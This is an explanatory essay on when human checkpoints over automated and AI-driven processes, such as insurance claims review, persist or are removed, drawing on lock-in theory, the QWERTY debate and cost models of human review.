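# When human oversight roles survive automation and when they are removed

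## What is a human checkpoint, and what does it mean for one to survive?

Many automated processes have a human checkpoint, a point where a person must approve, check or be able to stop the work. For example, a pilot watches an autopilot, and a bank officer releases a transfer that software has prepared. Some checkpoints have lasted for decades after they stopped being technically necessary, while others were removed as soon as doing so saved money. Economists use the theory of lock-in to explain why arrangements can outlast their usefulness, and it may or may not apply to human roles. Testing whether it does requires a clear definition of survival, because a person can stay in a role long after the role has stopped affecting the process.

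For example, an insurer might let an AI system settle small claims. A customer reports a freezer full of spoiled food after a power cut. The system reads the policy, checks the weather, looks for signs of fraud and proposes a sum. A clerk must then approve the payment before the insurer pays.

In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched a system very close to this in Australia, called Project Nemo, for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, it uses seven AI agents, each a program with one task. One plans the work, one handles data security, and others check the coverage, the weather and the risk of fraud and calculate the payout. The last, an audit agent, summarizes what the others decided for a person, who makes the payment decision. That final review comes less than five minutes after the customer files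 the claim.

A person who works with an AI system is a checkpoint only if the AI drives the decision and the person steps in to correct or supervise it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop". It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems where the person does the work and the AI is a tool, as it would be if the clerk settled the claims and only consulted a fraud score.

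### In, on and out of the loop

A clerk is in the loop if each payment waits for the clerk's approval. If payments go out after an hour unless the clerk stops them, the clerk is on the loop. A clerk who only gets a list on Friday of what the system paid that week is out of the loop.

A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it runs by itself but they can redirect it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They point out that a widely used scale of automation levels hides this difference by making it look like one more small step toward autonomy. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time, so moving up one level turns a gate into a switch. A mandatory sign-off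 remains a gate however routine it has become, so a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading is still fully in the loop.

There is less agreement about when a person is out of the loop. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI in software security, counts a person who receives a summary after the fact as out of the loop. Baum and Laux would count that person as on the loop, in a delayed form, provided the reviews change how the system handles later cases. Ghanem's definition is more useful for deciding whether anyone can stop a given payment, because the money has gone by the time the person reads the summary.

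Companies use "human in the loop" loosely. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* applies the term to designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene, which in the terms above is a person on the loop. The same page reports that 49.7% of German pet-insurance claims ran through fully automated processing in 2025, with uncertain cases routed to a human expert. Allianz therefore has no gate on about half of its German pet claims, although it has one on spoiled-food claims in Australia.

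Practitioners tend to expect human oversight to loosen. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all interviewees agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The exception was defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do. These are forecasts by people who build and run such systems, and they don't show how often oversight is actually loosened.

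### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who insist on a human rarely specify what the human is for. The paper lists nine possible reasons to include one. Three matter most in arguments about automation: catching errors, carrying responsibility, and being able to stop the process.

The most obvious role of a human checkpoint is to catch errors, and Crootof and colleagues describe a case where its absence did harm. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. With no human involved, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, the error rate was lower but still very high, at 44%. The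 gap suggests that reviewers caught some errors, but it is not a clean measure of their effect because the cases they reviewed may have differed from the others to begin with.

A person can bear responsibility for a decision without catching any errors. Maria Janssen of Allianz Services says that at Allianz "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional". Crootof and colleagues accept such an arrangement as legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", blamed for outcomes beyond their control. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had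 control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that these setups often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warns lawmakers against scapegoating.

Being able to stop the process matters most when the fault lies in the whole system. Suppose a weather feed breaks and reports storms everywhere. Each claim the clerk sees then looks fine, with a policy, a reported storm and a modest sum. Someone has to notice that claims have tripled in clear weather and stop the process. Ghanem argues that a halt from outside the system is the only control that still works when an attacker has corrupted the models doing the checking. Ghanem thinks an independent automatic trigger could start the halt, but a person must still decide whether to trust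 the trigger and what threshold to set.

The jobs can therefore be separated. Ghanem holds that neither answering for a system nor being able to halt it requires a person to approve individual actions. The insurer could stop having the clerk approve payments and still have a claims manager who answers for the results and can shut the system down.

The other reasons on Crootof and colleagues' list include explaining a decision to the person it affects, respecting that person's dignity, and slowing things down on purpose. A customer whose claim the insurer refuses may want a human to hear their story even if the human reaches the same answer, and counting errors doesn't measure that benefit.

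### Legacy components, and how far a person resembles one

Software engineers call a part a legacy component when they keep it mainly because they built other parts around it. A part they would choose again today is not a legacy component, even if it is thirty years old. The insurer's payment ledger might be a legacy component. Nobody would write it that way today, but the tax reports, the link to the bank and the audit software all read its peculiar file format, so replacing it means changing and retesting every one of them. The switching cost is the one-off cost of changing a process, including redesign, retraining and new approval. The old ledger stays as long as that cost exceeds what a better one would save.

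A human role can become embedded in the same way. Suppose the ledger rejects any payment record without an approver's staff number, and auditors draw their samples by approver. Suppose also that letters to customers give the clerk's name, and the fraud team routinely phones the clerk about odd-looking receipts. To remove the clerk, an engineer has to find and replace all of these connections, including those, like the phone calls, that aren't in any diagram.

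The comparison holds so far, but it weakens once the component can act for itself. Unlike a ledger, people have a stake in keeping their roles and can bargain to do so. Crootof and colleagues describe "warm body" roles, in which a human stays in the loop to protect the job and hardly needs to contribute to the result. They are not surprised that the American Medical Association, which represents more doctors than any other American body, prefers the term "augmented" to "artificial" intelligence.

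People also tire, whereas the ledger handles its thousandth record exactly as it handled the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users of AI agents who face one approval request after another and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue, from a review of other researchers' studies, that long use of automated systems wears down the skills that oversight needs. If they are right, the job of overseeing an automated system makes people worse at it over time.

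With experience, a clerk may learn which receipts are too neat. But experience can also make people less independent of the machine they oversee, even as they become more fluent with it. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come, over time, from the warning system the clinician oversees.

When the clerk retires, the insurer can choose not to hire another, and a role that no one would have dared to abolish ends. The analogy therefore misleads in both directions, because bargaining can make a role harder to remove than any file format, while turnover lets an employer drop a role quietly in a way it can't drop a ledger.

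### Telling the outcomes apart

Once a machine can do the work, a checkpoint can end up in any of four conditions.

| Outcome | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Working checkpoint | It prevents more harm than it costs | A process designed today would include it |
| Legacy checkpoint | It stays because removal costs too much or a rule forbids it | A process designed today would omit it |
| Nominal checkpoint | The person is present but hardly ever changes an outcome | The person corrects far less than the machine's known error rate calls for |
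| Removal | No one at that point must approve or check the work, or can stop it | The process runs to its end whatever anyone there does |

Moving the clerk out of the loop counts as removal, but moving the clerk from in the loop to on the loop does not, because the clerk can still stop a payment. A checkpoint can be both nominal and legacy, since the nominal condition concerns what the person does and the legacy condition concerns why the post exists.

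New processes provide some evidence on the redesign test. Allianz built Nemo from scratch in under 100 days and included a human payment decision, so at least one designer starting afresh wanted the role. This isn't conclusive, because designers may add a person for reassurance. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are "stand-ins", there to show that somebody has done something about the risk. A working checkpoint has to be justified by the harm it prevents, and whether it is depends on wages, the cost of mistakes and the cost of finding them.

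For the nominal test, Ghanem proposes comparing how often the reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is measurably wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a fallible machine is not really reviewing its decisions. Suppose the insurer's system gets 300 claims in 10,000 wrong. A clerk who changes 250 decisions, 220 of them rightly, catches about 73% of the errors. But the override rate alone can be misleading. A clerk who changed 300 decisions at random would match the machine's error rate, yet catch only about nine errors and reverse about 291 correct decisions. Ghanem therefore also suggests adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer finds.

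Both measures need an error rate from a source other than the clerk. Allianz has a suitable source in its dashboards, which compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. Both measures also cover only how well a person catches errors. A person whose job is to halt the system may go years without doing so, and Baum and Laux rightly don't call this person idle, since they would have intervened if an output had been bad. Timed halt drills, another of Ghanem's indicators, are a better measure of that job than any override rate.

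The same clerk can pass through all four conditions. In the first year, the system gets 300 of 10,000 claims wrong and the clerk catches most of them, so the checkpoint works. Then the system improves until it gets only ten in 10,000 wrong, and the clerk catches seven. The clerk is still checking properly, since a good checker should rarely need to override an accurate system. But seven small mistakes cost less than a salary, and nobody designing the process now would include the post. It stays because the ledger requires a staff number, which makes it a legacy checkpoint. Some years later, the volume has tripled and the clerk approves a claim every few seconds. When the insurer plants 50 faulty claims, the clerk passes 48, so the checkpoint is now nominal as well. Finally, the insurer replaces the ledger with one that has no staff-number field, small payments go out without a clerk's approval,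 and the clerk moves to disputed claims.

The order is not fixed. If the clerk had stopped reading in the first year, when 300 errors were still coming through, the checkpoint would have been nominal but not a legacy, because a process designed afresh would still have included a working check there. This case is more dangerous because everyone who looks at the process chart believes the errors are being caught.

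The insurer has employed one clerk throughout, so headcount is very weak evidence of whether a human checkpoint has survived. State Farm, the largest home and car insurer in the United States, plans to add about 3,000 people to its claims workforce, an increase of about 10%, starting in 2027, according to Claims Journal's *State Farm Says It's Adding 3,000 More Jobs in Claims Next Year* (2026). In May, Fortune (2026) had reported that the company was relying on AI to speed up claims. A firm could do both while checking its AI closely, or while hardly checking it at all and using the new staff for something else.

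## What does lock-in theory claim, and does the QWERTY keyboard support it?

The clerk in the insurer's claims office may keep the job because the payment ledger requires a staff number, whatever the clerk now contributes. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present costs and benefits. Lock-in is a stronger idea, a state that no one will leave on their own even where another might be better for everyone. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists have argued since 1990 over whether it is a case of lock-in. Their debate bears on human checkpoints because lock-in theory claims both that old arrangements persist and that some of them are mistakes, and showing that a checkpoint has persisted does not show that it is a mistake.

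### Arthur's model

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It is based on increasing returns, meaning that a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. For example, when many people use a machine, engineers improve it and mechanics learn to repair it.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, each when an old machine breaks down, and must keep whichever technology they choose. Half of them, the R-buyers, prefer A, and the other half, the S-buyers, prefer B. Each earlier adopter of a technology also adds a fixed amount to what the next buyer gets from it. An R-buyer gets a + r·nA from A and b + r·nB from B, where nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, r is the gain per earlier adopter,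 and a is larger than b. An R-buyer therefore chooses B when it leads A by more than (a − b)/r adopters.

Suppose an R-buyer values A at 10 and B at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. B then needs a lead of more than 20 adopters to outweigh the difference of 2. If 30 people have A and 50 have B, both are worth 13 to the R-buyer, who could choose either. If one more person has B, it is worth 13.1 and the R-buyer chooses it. S-buyers would choose B anyway. Each purchase then lengthens B's lead, so every later buyer chooses B too.

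Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead moves up or down by one with each new buyer, like a running tally of coin tosses. One technology is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, which takes a little over 400 buyers on average. Early luck matters a lot, because a technology that happens to get ten ahead will win about three times in four, even though buyers' tastes are evenly split.

Someone who knew every buyer's preferences still couldn't predict which technology would win. A government couldn't easily reverse the result either. When B leads by 50, an R-buyer gets 3 more from B than from A, so a subsidy of 1 on A wouldn't change that buyer's choice, and the gap is wider for the next buyer. Without increasing returns (r = 0), R-buyers always take A and S-buyers always take B, so the market splits about evenly whatever order buyers arrive in.

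*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, describes a case that fits human checkpoints better than the main model does. Arthur thought that the most common real case was one in which people adopt a technology for good reasons and conditions later change, but by then the users and the surrounding machinery have adapted to it. The examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Most checkpoints also began for good reason, with a person posted beside a machine that often went wrong.

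The same numbers can represent this case if all buyers are R-buyers before conditions change and S-buyers afterwards. Suppose 15 R-buyers took A before the change. The first S-buyer then gets 9.5 from A and 10 from B, so they choose B, and A falls out of use. If 30 R-buyers had taken A, the first S-buyer would get 11 from A, so they and everyone after them would choose A. Whether an arrangement survives after the original reason for it is gone depends on how widely it had been adopted by then.

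### David's typewriter

The economic historian Paul David brought the QWERTY story into economics with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), four years before Arthur's paper appeared in print. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming, and the gunmaker Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Better engineering soon eliminated the jamming, and some rival machines had an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rivals began to offer QWERTY as well.

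David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was learned on Remington's layout. He argues that three conditions then locked in that layout.

One condition was technical interrelatedness. Typewriters and typing skills were of little use unless they matched, so neither could change alone. Another was economies of scale. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn the layout, which gave more offices reason to buy the machines. The last condition was that investment in typing skill was hard to reverse. Manufacturers adapted their machines to typists' existing skills because changing a keyboard was cheap and retraining a typist was expensive. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could take the new skill to another firm.

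Besides explaining why QWERTY persisted, David argued that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in 1932, and David reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that its advantage repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

### The evidence on the keyboards

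In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. They tried several major libraries for the Navy study that David and others had cited before finding a copy at a Dvorak enthusiasts' organisation in Vermont.

*Typing Errors*, Liebowitz and Margolis's 1996 article in *Reason*, describes a Navy experiment that retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. A comparison group of 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and gained only 28%. But the experimenters measured the groups differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which raised that group's starting speed and lowered its final one. Liebowitz and Margolis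 calculated that the change to the starting speed alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was then the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, and a later researcher, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment personally.

Strong ran his own test in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which was considering changing keyboards across the federal government. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they took well over 25 days to get back to their old QWERTY speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

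Strong's test is also open to question. It had only ten typists in each group, and, as Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports, Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of having been biased before it began. Two later studies suggest that the difference in speed is small. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training, and typists at Oregon State University had reached 97.6% of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a second group the same extra practice on QWERTY. If the Western Electric figure is right, and the typists did no other work while training, each would need about 4,000 hours of typing to make up the lost time, which is roughly two years of full-time work rather than ten days.

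These retraining studies address whether an employer should convert the typists it has. David asked a larger question, whether the world would have done better to start on another layout, and retraining studies can't settle that because beginners have no old habit to unlearn. Evidence from the 1880s and 1890s is more useful. Most offices that bought a typewriter then had no typist yet, so a maker with a faster keyboard had a real chance. Rival machines competed and sometimes won. In 1888, Thomas Osborne reached 126 words a minute on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that the other layouts had no real advantage. That goes a little too far, because David's theory also predicts that a slightly better layout would lose. It is fair to say that nobody has shown a large advantage for any of them.

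Any harm QWERTY did has probably shrunk over time. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, points out that most people now compose at the keyboard, where how fast they think limits them more than how fast they type. On that view, QWERTY was technically inefficient only between Dvorak's invention and the personal computer, when typing pools copied out other people's drafts.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

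Liebowitz and Margolis had a more general objection that does not depend on the keyboard case. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* divides path dependence into three degrees.

In the first degree, past choices constrain the present but do no harm. A country that drives on the left could just as well have driven on the right. In the second degree, people chose sensibly but later learned that another path would have been better. They may regret the choice, but no one could have known better at the time, and changing it now would cost more than it would gain. Only the third degree is a remediable error. A better arrangement was feasible, and someone knew or could have known it, but people still ended up with the worse one. Most real path dependence, they argue, is of the first two kinds, and writers on the subject use the plausibility of these cases to support claims about the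 third.

The insurer's clerk can illustrate all three degrees. If a clerk's approval and an automatic spot check work equally well, and the insurer has the clerk because its founder liked signatures, the dependence is first-degree. If the insurer built its ledger around the clerk twenty years ago, when no software could judge a claim, and rebuilding it now would cost more than keeping the clerk, the dependence is second-degree. The dependence is third-degree if the insurer keeps the old ledger even though everyone concerned knows that a new one would repay its full cost. Most legacy checkpoints that survive because of switching costs are therefore second-degree, and keeping them is still the right decision.

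Liebowitz and Margolis argue that remediable errors should be rare because whoever corrects them can profit. They take one of Arthur's own examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster as adoption grows. Buyers who look only at the next payoff choose A, although B would be better for any market larger than thirty or fifty, depending on how one reads the payoffs. The same payoffs could describe two towns, each owned by one landowner, with firms choosing where to settle. If 100 firms are coming, B's owner can afford to spend up to 2,090 to attract them and A's owner only 1,450, because B will eventually produce more rent, so the better town wins the bidding. A patent holder can likewise attract early buyers to a better technology by selling it cheaply.

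Proponents of lock-in theory cite the contest between video formats as an example. Sony put its Betamax recorder on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines, which recorded for four hours against Betamax's two. Within months they were outselling Betamax. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the mathematics, still lists VHS beside QWERTY as an inferior technology that won. If buyers wanted longer playing time, the contest is better evidence that an early lead can fail than it is of lock-in.

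In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) objects that this way of sorting cases misses the point. He argues that the third degree is nearly empty by definition, because if everyone would gain by leaving a state, even after paying all the costs of organising the move, rational people would have left already. David and Arthur had used "lock-in" to mean a stable state that a system does not leave without an outside shock, and such a state may be good, bad or as good as any other. David also complains that the critics consider only remedies that private parties can arrange among themselves, when a government might be able to organise a change that no market would.

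The more damaging point is that people stop noticing some costs. Users of a flawed system patch it, and each time, another patch may be a better investment than starting again. David (1999) gives the example of the millennium bug in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, expecting the world to spend about $300 billion repairing old software. Each repair made sense at the time, but the total was still a cost of earlier choices, and anyone who judges only the present state will leave it out. An insurer pays such a cost when it adds a dashboard, then a reminder, then a second reviewer to an approval step that works badly.

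In the same paper, David argues that those who say a market picked the best option should have to show it, because economic theory gives no reason to presume so where there are increasing returns. In his view, the reply that firms would have switched if switching were profitable assumes the conclusion. His logic is sound, but it doesn't establish the 1985 article's factual claim that QWERTY was "the wrong system," which relied on a study that does not support it.

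Later research has narrowed the conditions under which a group gets stuck with an inferior standard. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, proved that firms with identical preferences and complete information will not stay stuck, but that firms unsure of one another's preferences can. Laboratory experiments are consistent with the first finding. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had participants choose repeatedly between two competing platforms and gave the worse one a head start, but the participants still moved to the better one. However, people in a small laboratory market can see what each option pays and easily switch in the next round. An industry with thousands of trained workers and years of investment has neither advantage. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that an early lead is enough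 to lock people in, but provide much less evidence about expensive commitments.

### Rules and the people who defend them

In Arthur's model, each buyer chooses whichever technology gives them the highest return, and nobody works to keep technology A in place. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that government is more prone to lock-in than markets are, partly because people in politics do defend existing arrangements. A firm with a bad process loses customers to its rivals, but a bad law usually faces no such competition. Legislators often make rules hard to change on purpose, so that they outlast the next election. People who benefit from a rule can also use the money or authority it gives them to protect it.

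Pierson had earlier studied attempts to cut welfare programmes under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The programmes had created large groups of beneficiaries, and governments that wanted cuts had to contend with them. Political scientists call it policy feedback when a rule creates the constituency that later defends it.

Ending this kind of persistence requires a different approach from ending QWERTY's. Typists and manufacturers stuck with a poor layout might all gain if they changed together, so an agreed date and a common plan could be enough. When a rule has defenders, some people lose even from a perfectly coordinated change, and reformers have to compensate or outvote them.

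### From keyboards to human roles

Technical interrelatedness applies to human roles almost unchanged. The clerk's approval is an input to the ledger, the auditors' samples and the fraud team's phone calls. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares the information channels and codes that an organisation depends on to long-lived capital equipment. Staff learn whom to ask and what a signature means, and a firm that removes the clerk has to rebuild that knowledge elsewhere.

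Strict lock-in, where no one can usefully switch alone, needs connections that cross from one organisation to another, however. David stressed that nobody had designed the typewriting system as a whole, so nobody could change machines, schools and typists together. An insurer owns its ledger and employs its clerk, so it can change both in one project if the savings cover the cost, much as the landowner in Liebowitz and Margolis's example can plan for a whole town. A role whose connections all lie inside one firm therefore faces only a switching cost. But the insurer can't change its bank's demand for a named approver, or an outside auditor's methods.

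Hard-to-reverse training also helps preserve oversight roles, but the people who would need retraining are different. Offices kept QWERTY because typists were costly to retrain and keyboards were cheap to change. An insurer that removes a claims clerk has to retrain everyone who relied on the clerk, so their habits protect the post. A clerk who spent years learning a skill that no other employer will pay for also has a strong motive to resist removal.

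A role also costs more to keep than a keyboard layout. Nobody pays to keep QWERTY, which at most slows each typist a little, and few people notice. The clerk's monthly salary appears in the budget, so a manager can ask at each new budget whether the post is still worth the money. A checkpoint therefore needs stronger protection than a keyboard layout to last as long.

Organised defenders can supply that protection, and they matter far more for roles than they did for typewriters. People who hold a role can bargain, strike and lobby, as flight engineers and train crews have done. Pierson's mechanism fits them well. A law that requires a licensed person to sign creates a group of licence holders, who then have a reason to defend the law and an association through which to do it. They may be right about its value. But a working checkpoint and a legacy checkpoint can have equally determined defenders,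 so the strength of the defence is little help in telling them apart.

The gain from other people's adoption, which drives Arthur's model, mostly does not carry over to human oversight roles. A track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it, as *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains. But an insurer gains very little when a rival employs a claims clerk. Other firms' choices do have some weak effects. Colleges will train checkers if many firms hire them, and a firm that alone drops a customary check may look negligent in court if something goes wrong. In Arthur's terms, the gain per earlier adopter might be 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a typewriter. A firm would then give up a preference worth 2 only if the other option led by more than 200 adopters. If the gain is zero, no lead is large enough, and each firm follows its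 own costs.

This implies that where no law, union or outside partner requires the role, firms in the same industry should differ in whether they keep it, and it should disappear firm by firm as each finds that removing it saves money. If the role instead persists across a whole industry after most firms would save money by ending it, the cause is more likely to be rules, people defending the role or connections between firms than Arthur's mechanism.

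### How removal locks in

Interrelatedness, training and defenders can also make a removal hard to reverse. Suppose the insurer buys a new ledger with no field for an approver. It now pays claims in seconds, and other departments plan around that speed. The clerks find other work, and after a few years without recruits the local college closes its course. Customers used to same-day payment would object to a delay. The former clerks might have argued for the check, but they have dispersed and no longer have an association.

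A human role gains little value when other firms keep it too, but its automated replacement can gain a lot as more firms adopt it. If many insurers use the same claims software, each new customer gives the vendor money and difficult cases to improve it with, which is the learning through use that Arthur had in mind. Each insurer that automates also reduces the supply of clerks trained to check claims for the rest. Suppose every insurer prefers keeping its clerk by a margin of 2, and each firm that has already automated adds 0.1 to the appeal of automating. A few insurers automate anyway, perhaps because they are short of cash. Once more than 20 have done so, the next insurer automates as well, although it would have kept its clerk had it decided earlier. After that nobody hires a clerk, and an observer who sees only this result might conclude that clerks were never worth their pay.

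Some of those insurers may later discover a kind of fraud that clerks used to catch and the software misses. To restore the clerks' role, an insurer would have to change the ledger, find someone to train new clerks and pay customers more slowly. The first insurer to try would have to do this while its rivals still paid in seconds.

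## When does it pay a firm to keep the human?

Where no law, union or outside partner requires a human checkpoint, a firm can decide by its own costs whether to keep one.

### The break-even rule

For a single firm, a check is worth keeping while

error rate × catch rate × loss per error × share of the loss the firm bears > cost of review + cost of delay.

The catch rate is the fraction of the machine's errors that the person finds and corrects. Both sides of the rule are amounts per case.

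Suppose the insurer's system gets 2% of claims wrong, the clerk catches 60% of those errors, and each error that gets through costs $50. If the insurer bears the whole loss, the clerk's check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $50 = $0.60 a claim. Review and delay cost $0.40 a claim, so the insurer gains $0.20 a claim by keeping the clerk. If a better system then halves the error rate to 1% and the clerk still catches 60% of errors, the check is worth only $0.30 and the insurer loses $0.10 a claim. The insurer breaks even at an error rate of about 1.3%.

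The insurer may not bear the whole loss from errors, because a customer who is underpaid and never complains bears that loss instead. If the insurer bears half, the check is worth $0.30 a claim to it even at 2% errors, and removing the clerk saves it $0.10 a claim. But customers then lose $0.30 a claim, so society is $0.20 a claim worse off. The clerk's post is still a working checkpoint, but an insurer designing the process from scratch would leave it out unless someone made the insurer liable for the other half of the loss.

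*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents. It counts all the errors that remain after review, including any that the reviewer introduces. If the clerk also introduces errors into 0.5% of the claims that the system got right, about 1.3% of claims are wrong after review, not the 0.8% that the catch rate alone would suggest. The check then prevents about $0.36 of loss per claim and no longer covers its cost.

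By the same analysis, no single confidence threshold suits every field on a document. If a misread account number costs $5,000, the clerk's check pays for itself as long as the system misreads at least about one in 7,500. For a $5 mistake, the error rate would have to exceed 13%.

Whether the check pays can change from one week to the next because the cost of delay varies. Suppose $0.30 of the check's $0.40 cost is the clerk's time and $0.10 is the cost of making customers wait. After a storm, claims pile up, and each minute the clerk spends on one claim delays all those behind it. If the cost of delay rises to $0.35, the check costs $0.65 and no longer pays, even at a 2% error rate. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers respond to such congestion by checking more selectively.

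Some work is also much cheaper to check than other work. A clerk can compare a date and a sum with a receipt at a glance, but to check whether a customer has exaggerated a loss, the clerk must redo most of the assessment. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking limits what regulated firms can deploy more than the error rate does. A tool that extracts data can pay for itself even if a person reviews everything, but a tool for judgement-heavy work can't, so the firm's realistic options for that work are to leave it with a person or to let the machine do it with little checking.

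### How thoroughly to check

The rule above treats the catch rate as fixed, but it can change with how long a person checks, and a checker's attention can fade when errors become rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check an AI draft. In the main example, when a draft contains an error, it takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, while an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

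Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate checks just long enough to bring the share of drafts that go out wrong down to about 0.85%, whether the machine errs in 2% of drafts or 20%. A better machine therefore saves time but doesn't improve the finished work until checking has stopped. Each tenfold fall in the error rate removes about 11.5 minutes of checking, so the job shrinks gradually before it disappears. This gradual decline depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people find errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models a worker who also decides whether to delegate the task, finds abrupt switches in behaviour.

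A firm can apply either rule only if it knows how often its machine is wrong. In Lijo's example, before a firm can safely stop checking, it must audit 352 drafts and find no errors, which makes it 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Overestimating the machine's reliability also does more harm than underestimating it. When a machine errs in more than 8.5% of drafts, a worker who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes a task, counting the extra errors, while one who thinks it ten times less reliable loses seven.

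### When the switching cost protects the role

At a 1% error rate, the insurer would save $0.10 a claim without the clerk. But the ledger and the audits depend on the clerk's approval. Suppose redesigning them costs $400,000. With a million claims a year, the insurer saves $100,000 a year and recovers the cost in four years. Many managers would turn that down, and the clerk's post would survive as a legacy checkpoint. With ten million claims a year, the insurer recovers the cost in about five months.

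The cost of redesigning the work does not necessarily grow with the number of claims, so large firms will probably remove human checkpoints before small ones do, even if both use the same software and have equally good clerks. That cost can still be very large where a task is tied to many others, as the telephone operator's was.

The protection weakens as the machine improves, but only up to a point. At 0.5% errors the check is worth $0.15, so removing it saves $0.25 a claim, and an insurer with a million claims a year recovers its $400,000 cost in about 19 months. Even if the machine makes no errors, removing the check can't save more than the $0.40 it costs. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would then save $40,000 a year and need ten years to recover the $400,000, so it might keep the clerk anyway.

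Removing the role also costs less if the insurer has to replace its ledger anyway. Leaving out the approver field might then add only $50,000 to the project, which the savings on a million claims would repay in six months. A role that has looked secure for a decade can therefore disappear in a routine software upgrade.

A switching cost can keep a human checkpoint in place whether the checkpoint is good or bad. The insurer that bears only half the loss at 2% errors also saves $0.10 a claim by removing its clerk, so it needs four years to recover the $400,000 switching cost. During those four years, the cost of working around an awkward ledger keeps the clerk in place, which prevents $300,000 of customer losses a year.

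### Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

It can pay a firm to have a human check only the cases about which its system is least certain. Suppose the insurer's system gets 100 claims in 10,000 wrong, and 80 of those errors are among the 1,000 claims about which it is least certain. Checking all 10,000 costs $4,000 and catches 60 errors, which saves $3,000, so the insurer loses $1,000. Checking only the uncertain 1,000 costs $400 and catches 48 errors, which saves $2,400, so the insurer gains $2,000.

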